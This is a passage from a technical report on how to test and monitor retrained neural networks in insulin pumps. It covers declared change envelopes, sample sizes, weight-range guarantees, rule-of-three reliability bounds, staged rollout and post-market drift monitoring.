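An update that improves average performance can still change decisions that nobody meant to change. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, November 2026) proposes that developers describe, before training, the region where an update may change a model's behaviour, called a declared change envelope. They publish a hash of the description so that nobody can redraw the region afterwards to fit the result. Engineers then run the old and new versions on the same inputs and count every changed decision outside the region.

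For example, the pump's manufacturer might retrain the meal detector to recognize fatty meals, which raise glucose slowly. It could declare that the detector's decisions may change only when glucose has been rising slowly for at least an hour. At all other times, the new version should detect a meal exactly when the old one does. The test compares the two versions with each other, so nobody has to know whether the wearer was really eating, which is a major advantage because food records are so poor. The declared set of situations has to be small, because a manufacturer that declared every situation would always pass.

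In Usama and Qadir's experiments, narrow updates changed far more than intended. When an update taught a model a subject or a new rule, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared region. One update, which trained a model on medical questions, changed 22.1% of the answers to medical questions and 9.9% of the answers to other questions. Because more than 80% of the questions were not medical, only a third of all the changed answers were to medical questions.

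An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this. Accuracy on the non-medical questions rose by 1.1 points, while 7.7% of the answers switched from right to wrong or the reverse. In a pump, changes that cancel out on average could still harm wearers for whom the new decision is wrong.

The most effective remedy was to penalize the new model during training whenever its answers to a set of unlabelled questions differed from the old model's. This reduced the changes outside the medical region from 9.9% to 3.3%, and a stronger penalty reduced them to 1.4%, although some of the small medical gain was lost. UVA's imitation training works in much the same way, so a pump manufacturer could train each new network to imitate its predecessor wherever the manufacturer has not declared a change.

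All these measurements come from language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, mostly answering multiple-choice questions. They don't show how far an update's effects would spread in a pump's network of about 10,000 weights, and nobody appears to have measured this in device firmware.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the manufacturer wants 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of decisions outside the declared region have changed. If the true share were 5%, the chance of seeing no change in n independent cases would be 0.95 multiplied by itself n times. The manufacturer therefore needs the smallest n for which:

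0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The manufacturer must fix the sample at 59 cases in advance and find no changes in any of them. A plan that allows one change needs 93 cases.

If engineers check the result after every case and stop as soon as it looks good enough, they get many chances to be lucky. In a simulation by Usama and Qadir with a limit of 2%, recalculating an ordinary confidence bound every five cases wrongly passed 33% of updates that were exactly at the limit, instead of the intended 5%. Their formula for continuous checking corrects for this. When no changes appear, it requires:

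(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This takes 158 cases. The factor n + 1 is the price of being allowed to stop at any time.

For the pump, 5% is a very loose limit, because it would allow about 14 changed decisions per wearer per day, or 1.4 million a day across 100,000 wearers. Testing against a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 cases with a fixed sample size and about 12,400 with continuous checking, and that limit would still allow 28,800 changed decisions a day across those wearers. Faults much rarer than 0.1% may show up only after release.

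The test also counts all changes equally, which doesn't suit a network that sets doses, because almost every dose will differ slightly between versions. The manufacturer therefore has to choose a tolerance and count only larger differences. The first replacement update would have no declared region, because the network should copy the old algorithm everywhere. In UVA's pilot, 99% of the differences were below 0.0317 units, so a tolerance of that size would count about 1% of the decisions as changed.

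### Why 59 readings are not 59 cases

The formulas assume independent cases, so 59 successive readings from one wearer are not enough, even though a pump produces that many in less than five hours. Glucose usually changes little in the five minutes between readings, and the person, the sensor and the insulin already delivered stay the same. If the two versions give the same output at 2:00 on a quiet night, they will almost certainly do so at 2:05. The 59 readings might therefore show only that the versions give the same output for one person asleep.

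A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information repeated readings contain:

effective number of cases = readings ÷ (1 + (readings − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between the results for any two readings from the same person were only 0.1, a full day of 288 readings would be worth about 10 independent cases. The safest approach is to choose 59 wearers at random and one random moment from each. Engineers can use more readings per person, but should then analyse the results by person.

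Random moments mostly come from ordinary hours, so a test that samples them can miss changes in rare situations. If glucose is falling quickly at night in 1% of readings, an update could change every decision in that situation and still meet the 5% limit. Usama and Qadir found that an update can change little on average while completely changing how one type of case is handled. The manufacturer should run separate tests for the most dangerous situations, such as falling glucose at night, the hours after exercise and recovery from a false low. Each test would need its own 59 cases, and more if the manufacturer wants 95% confidence in all the results together.

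Unintended changes can also add up over several updates. Usama and Qadir applied four ordinary updates in a row to each of two models. Outside all the declared regions, 19.0% of one model's decisions and 41.1% of the other's then differed from those of the original version. With the training penalty, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%. A manufacturer should therefore compare each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor.

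### Limits set before the update exists

The methods so far test a network after engineers have trained it. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead calculates a permitted range for each weight in advance. Any network with all its weights inside their ranges meets a chosen requirement, such as at least 80% accuracy on the original task. If retraining moves a weight outside its range, the method moves it back to the nearest permitted value. For example, if the range is 0.35 to 0.46, a retrained weight of 0.52 becomes 0.46.

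To prove that a set of weight ranges is safe, the method calculates the worst output that any network within those ranges could produce. The proof therefore covers networks that nobody has trained yet, whereas a proof about a single network keeps the weights fixed and varies only the inputs. It holds for any new training data, including bad data.

The guarantee is narrower than the title suggests because it covers only average performance on the old task. A network could meet it and still give a dangerous dose in a rare situation. It doesn't ensure that the network learns anything new from the update, since leaving every weight unchanged would satisfy it. The guarantee also depends on the original network already meeting the requirement.

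The proof also relies on a sample of independent cases that represent actual use. Because a sample can be lucky, the measured result has to exceed the requirement by a safety allowance. For accuracy at 95% confidence, the allowance is:

√(ln 20 ÷ (2 × number of cases))

This is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 0.6 with 42,000. If the wearers or the sensors change, the old sample no longer represents actual use and the guarantee may not hold.

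Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on image recognition, hate-speech detection and the classification of reviews, not on medical devices. In deep networks the method overestimates how bad the worst case is, and it can allow almost no change to the early layers. This should be less of a problem in a pump's small network. The manufacturer could also calculate separate ranges for nights, exercise and ordinary days, and keep the weights within all of them.

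If the manufacturer keeps the original ranges for every later version, the method also prevents bio-creep on the chosen measure. The tenth update has to stay within the same ranges as the first, so losses can't add up beyond them.

### Which methods could go into a change plan?

In the United States, these tests would belong in the modification protocol of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). A comparison on sealed cases, with fixed margins and every released version as a reference, is ready to use. It uses familiar statistics, and Feng and colleagues designed their policies for an early FDA proposal for such plans. For the meal detector, the main expense would be obtaining new labelled meals for each test.

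Every protocol should also require the manufacturer to choose the network using one set of data and test it on another. The manufacturer could do this with Sunaryono's gate or a simple reserved test set. The protocol should state how many candidates the engineers may try and how often they may repeat the final test, because otherwise an FDA inspector can't tell a real gain from one due to chance.

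Declared change envelopes fit such a plan well because the manufacturer already has to describe each intended change in advance. Usama and Qadir cite these plans as a reason for their work. For the pump, the protocol would need to define the region using glucose and insulin data, set a tolerance for doses, and specify separate tests for dangerous situations. Engineers can do all this on recorded data without risk to wearers. Until someone has tried the method on a dosing network, it should supplement the sealed comparison, not replace it.

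Limits on the weights could be an additional safeguard for a small network, but they cannot replace testing the result. Feng's mixture of strategies is the least suitable, because the software in use would keep changing between reviews.

None of these methods can use recorded data to show what happens to glucose when a new version gives different doses. This matters little if almost every dose stays the same. If many doses change, the manufacturer may need a clinical trial, and a change that needs a trial is probably too significant to include in a plan.

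## How much use must pass before a rare fault would show?

Even a clinical trial of a new version is too small to reveal a failure that harms one wearer in 10,000 a year. Such a failure can be detected only through ordinary use by many people, so part of the evidence about an update comes after its release.

### The rule of three

One pump in use for a year is one device-year. Suppose the network causes serious harm at a constant rate of r failures per device-year, and that failures are independent. The chance of seeing none in N device-years is then e^(−rN). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of r at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

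e^(−rN) = 0.05, so rN = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the pump.

| Use without a failure | Device-years | Upper bound on the rate | The same rate across 100,000 pumps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 pumps for 30 days | 82 | 3.7% a year | about 3,650 failures a year |
| 100,000 pumps for 30 days | about 8,200 | 0.037% a year | about 36 failures a year |
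| 100,000 pumps for three years | 300,000 | 0.001% a year | 1 failure a year |

These figures hold only if the manufacturer learns of every failure. If wearers report only one in ten, the use required in each row is ten times as great, and the last row would take 30 years.

A clean record is also hard to achieve. A network with a failure rate of exactly one per 100,000 device-years would have only a 5% chance of going three years without a failure across the fleet. It would need to be nearly 60 times safer to have a 95% chance. A single failure wouldn't refute the claim, but it would raise the use needed to support it from three years of the whole fleet to about 4.7.

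Device-years are not interchangeable, although the calculation treats them as if they were. For example, a thousand volunteers in June will have few winter infections. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers cautious estimates that don't assume tests are independent, but no formula can replace data from a season in which nobody used the network.

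### Why testing before release can't settle the matter

One failure per 100,000 device-years is about one per 880 million hours. That is close to the civil aircraft requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, which Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used as an example in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They concluded that nobody had a way to demonstrate such reliability for complex software. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, because the statistical methods would need impractical amounts of testing.

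On test benches, 1,000 pumps would have to run for 300 years to accumulate enough use. The fleet could do so in three years, but patients would be wearing those pumps and exposed to any fault. Simulation is faster, and UVA's 4.5 million simulated days amount to about 12,000 patient-years. However, they provide evidence only about situations that the simulator includes.

Finding and fixing faults gives diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Engineers find and fix the faults that show most often first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less.

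In some large systems, about a third of the faults each showed only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault would have less than a 2% chance of appearing among 1,000 pumps in 30 days. Across 100,000 pumps, it would appear about 20 times a year.

Repairs can also make software worse, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse. In their view, the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by that repair. If each retrained network had to start from zero, a manufacturer that retrained every year would never collect three years of evidence on any version.

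### How far does the old version's record count?

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are unchanged. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, argue that this is too strict. They reason that a small change can drastically reduce reliability but rarely does, so the record from before the change should still count as some evidence.

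An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to calculate how much use is needed to support a claim about the failure rate. The assessor starts with a prior, which states how probable each failure rate seemed before the evidence, and updates it as failure-free use accumulates. Nobody can justify a complete prior for a neural network, so researchers at City, University of London and elsewhere developed conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below a certain level, and the method finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with them.

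*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works through an example with self-driving cars. To be 95% confident that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who cause 1.09 per 100 million miles, an assessor using the rule of three needs 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million such miles, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

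Suppose the company releases a new version after the old one has driven those 69 million miles. The table shows how many more miles the new version must drive. The last column applies the same calculation to the pump. It assumes a target of one failure per 100,000 device-years and nine months in which the whole fleet ran the old version without a failure.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Further clean use by 100,000 pumps |
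| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | none | none |
| 99% | about 19 million | about 2.5 months |
| 80% | about 170 million | about 22 months |
| Old record and prior beliefs ignored | 275 million | 3 years |

At 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice the mileage the old one did. The assessor had a strong belief about the old version's safety, but only a moderate one that the new version is no worse. The calculation also assumes that each version has a constant failure rate, that failures are independent, and that no failures occur.

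A very long record for the old version can even increase the amount of use required of the new one. The record makes the old version look almost perfect but doesn't reduce the doubt about whether the new one matches it. The method allows for the worst case, in which the old version was excellent and the new one isn't.

The most important figure is therefore the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar changes have reduced reliability. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 300 comparable updates, none of which reduced reliability, to support 99% confidence. Nobody has such a history for neural networks in devices that control treatment.

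The argument is better when engineers add an independent safety monitor and change nothing else, because the new system should then fail only in situations where the old one also failed. This isn't true of the replacement update, because a network that copies the old algorithm almost everywhere can still fail in a situation where the old algorithm worked. The new-function update can also fail in new situations, because it gives insulin that the old pump would not have given. The old record is still evidence about the motor and the alarms if the update doesn't change them, but not about doses after false meals.

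Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, prove that using the old version's estimated failure rates as the prior for a new version is too optimistic, even when the new version is certainly better. A very bad system would probably fail during a long test, so a test without failures is strong evidence against one. If the improvement turned a very bad system into a moderately bad one, the same test would be weaker evidence against it. In one of their examples, after 100,000 tests without a failure, the worst case is about 26 failures per million uses, while reusing the old estimate as the prior would give about 9.

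More recent work gives old evidence modest weight. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give an example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* in which 1,000 failure-free traffic scenarios in winter replace about 120 in summer, given 90% confidence that summer driving is no more dangerous. The car's software stays the same in their example, and they leave updates to future work. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), another approach also accounts for the chance that the software has no faults, which helps when the new version has seen little use.

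These methods come from work on nuclear plants and vehicles, and the pump's manufacturer would have to defend every belief it put into them. If each annual version inherited its predecessor's record, the pump could also slowly get worse through bio-creep, in which small declines between versions add up, while its record appeared to grow.

### One fault in every pump

A single event can trigger a fault in an update in thousands of pumps at once, whereas worn motors fail one pump at a time. The Oregon meal detector, for example, uses the time of day as an input. Suppose a similar network ran on all 100,000 pumps and misread the hour when the clocks went back, giving 1% of wearers a harmful dose. About 1,000 people would need help on the same night. If the update had been released in June, the fault would not have appeared in the first 30 days of use, even with every pump running it.

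Staged release limits the harm from faults that show early. If a fault harmed one wearer in 1,000 during the first month, an immediate release to everyone would harm about 100 people, while a first stage of 1,000 pumps would harm about one person. There is a 37% chance that the fault would harm nobody in that first stage, and the manufacturer would then go on to the next stage unaware of it.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how fast a fleet can safely grow. If the assessor starts out 92% sure that a system has no dangerous fault, a period of accident-free use supports 95% confidence that five times as much further use will also be accident-free. After 30 accident-free days with 1,000 pumps, the manufacturer could run 5,000 pumps for 30 days, then 30,000 for 30 days, then all 100,000 for 54 days. If it went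 straight from 1,000 pumps to 100,000, the 95% confidence would cover only the first day and a half.

The result depends heavily on the assessor's starting belief. If the assessor were only 50% sure there was no dangerous fault, the first 30 days would support just six more days with the same 1,000 pumps. Bishop and colleagues consider a high probability of no faults plausible for very simple systems, such as some safety monitors, but not generally for complex control functions that depend on machine learning. Most of the confidence in the pump would therefore have to come from the run-time guard and the limit on each dose.

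Their method applies only while the device and its use stay the same, and a single accident destroys the confidence built up so far. It also can't justify the first stage, because no record of use exists yet, so the first 1,000 wearers depend entirely on evidence from before the release.

### Comparison groups, stopping rules and rollback

People who take insulin have dangerous lows whatever software they use, so the manufacturer needs to know how many would have happened without the update. The best way to find out is to choose the first group at random from the wearers who have agreed to the update and compare them with those still waiting. Both groups then use the device in the same season and with the same sensor supplies.

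Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of wearers have a severe low in any month. The manufacturer would expect 20 cases among the first 1,000 pumps, and that number would typically vary by four or five by chance. If the update doubled the rate, 40 cases would stand out. An increase to 25 would look like chance, but if the update caused it, there would be 6,000 extra cases a year across the fleet. The manufacturer should therefore check the totals and also examine the log of each severe low to see whether an automatic dose came before it.

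The manufacturer should also decide before release what will stop the rollout. With 20 cases expected, the rule could be to pause at 35. Chance alone would trigger a pause in about one release in 700, while a doubled rate would trigger one about four times in five. A second rule might stop the rollout after a single severe low clearly caused by the network. If the rules run automatically, people under pressure to meet a launch date can't put off a pause to wait for another week's data.

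Stopping new installations doesn't protect people who already have the update. If the network caused one failure per 100 device-years, there would be about one failure every five weeks across 1,000 pumps, but about 19 a week across 100,000 pumps until the manufacturer noticed and acted. Rollback also takes time, because some pumps will be offline and the manufacturer has to warn wearers before it switches off meal detection.

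### When patients, sensors or insulin change

Even a locked network can become less safe after performing well at first, because the conditions around it change. Engineers call this drift. Children who wear the pump grow, sensors change, and some wearers switch to a faster insulin.

Telemetry can reveal several kinds of drift even if nobody confirms what the wearer ate. The manufacturer can track the noise in glucose readings, the number of meals the network detects per day, the size of its doses, and how often the guard overrides the network. The manufacturer can also compare these figures between sensor versions and age groups. If detected meals suddenly rose from three a day to four in users of one sensor, that would deserve investigation before anyone came to harm.

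Other failures would not show up in telemetry at all. If a new batch of sensors read 10 mg/dL too high, the pump would keep true glucose 10 mg/dL too low, but the telemetry would show good control because the same faulty readings would guide the doses and measure the results. Only an independent blood test would expose the error. Telemetry also misses pumps that have stopped reporting, and a fleet average can hide a problem in a small group. If 500 small children started having lows every night, the average for 100,000 wearers would barely change.

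Feng's method for approving updates relies on confirmed outcomes, so it excludes software that predicts the effect of a treatment, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment. The pump has the same problem, since its telemetry shows the glucose level after an automatic dose but not the level that would have followed if the pump had waited. To find out how many meals were real, the manufacturer could ask a random sample of wearers after each automatic dose.

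The choice of measure also matters. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulates a risk model over 12 months as the outcome's frequency gradually changes. The model still ranks patients by risk as well as before, but the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the true ones rises from 0.02 to 0.12. This is a toy example and doesn't show how common the problem is. But the Oregon system acts when its estimated probability of a meal exceeds a fixed threshold, so such drift could make it dose for more false meals even if it still ranked real meals above false ones.

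### What regulators expect, and how long recalls take

US manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury to the FDA once they learn that a device may have contributed to it. In its January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA encourages makers of AI devices to plan how they will monitor performance after release. The EU requires a monitoring plan for every device and, for a class III device such as the pump, a safety report updated at least once a year. Manufacturers there must also report any statistically significant rise in less serious incidents, identified by a method they chose in advance. Great Britain's stricter monitoring rules took effect in June 2025.

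None of these rules states how rare a fault the monitoring must be able to find. A manufacturer could comply with a system that relies on complaints, even though many lows go unreported. It could use the rule of three to set a target. The plan could then state the failure rate the manufacturer wants to rule out, the number of device-years this takes, and the share of failures it expects to notice.

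Recalls give a rough idea of how long it can take to find a problem. Among the 43 recalled AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, and a quarter took more than 1,092 days. If 100,000 pumps ran a faulty network for 458 days, they would accumulate about 125,000 device-years. At a rate of one failure per 1,000 device-years, that would mean about 125 failures. This comparison is rough because the 458 days start at authorisation rather than at the first sign of trouble, and many recalls concern hardware.

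Problems with use were the most common kind reported for the recalled devices, affecting 12 of the 43. They include people using a device differently from how its manufacturer expected, for example if wearers stopped announcing meals after the new-function update. Telemetry would clearly show the fall in announcements, provided someone had decided to look for it.

### Would these demands block every update?

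If a manufacturer had to rule out a failure rate above one per 100,000 device-years before release, it could never release anything, because only released pumps accumulate that much use. The old software may also have undiscovered faults, and people come to harm while they wait for something better. These points are correct, but they support some updates much more than others.

The old software's record limits how frequent its unknown faults could be. If 100,000 pumps had used it for five years without a certain kind of failure, the upper bound would be 0.6 such failures a year across the fleet. If a new network had run in every pump for 30 days without such a failure, the bound would be 36 a year. Both versions may have unknown faults, but the upper bound on their frequency would be 60 times as high for the new one.

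The harm from delay can still outweigh that difference. In the earlier invented case, the new-function update prevents 500 emergencies a year. After 30 clean days with 1,000 pumps, the evidence is still consistent with as many as 3,650 failures a year across the fleet, which is too many to justify giving the update to everyone. That upper bound falls below 500 after 600 device-years, or 30 days with about 7,300 pumps. The update would then prevent more emergencies than it caused even at the highest plausible failure rate, if the two kinds of emergency are equally serious. If the manufacturer noticed only one failure in ten, it would need about 73,000 pumps to reach the same bound in 30 days.

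Delay would lead to harm in this case as well. Releasing the update in stages of 1,000, 5,000 and 30,000 pumps, for 30 days each, would prevent about 110 fewer emergencies than an immediate release to everyone. Starting with people who often forget to announce meals would reduce that difference. The manufacturer would still need good evidence for the 500, because a guess about the benefit can't justify a known gap in the evidence about harm.

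The argument that delay causes harm is strongest when an update repairs a fault. If a fault in the old software injured 200 people a year, each month of delay would mean about 17 more injuries, and a quick release could be right even with considerable uncertainty about the new version. The argument fails for the replacement update on pumps that already work, because a wearer who waits another year for better evidence loses little or nothing.
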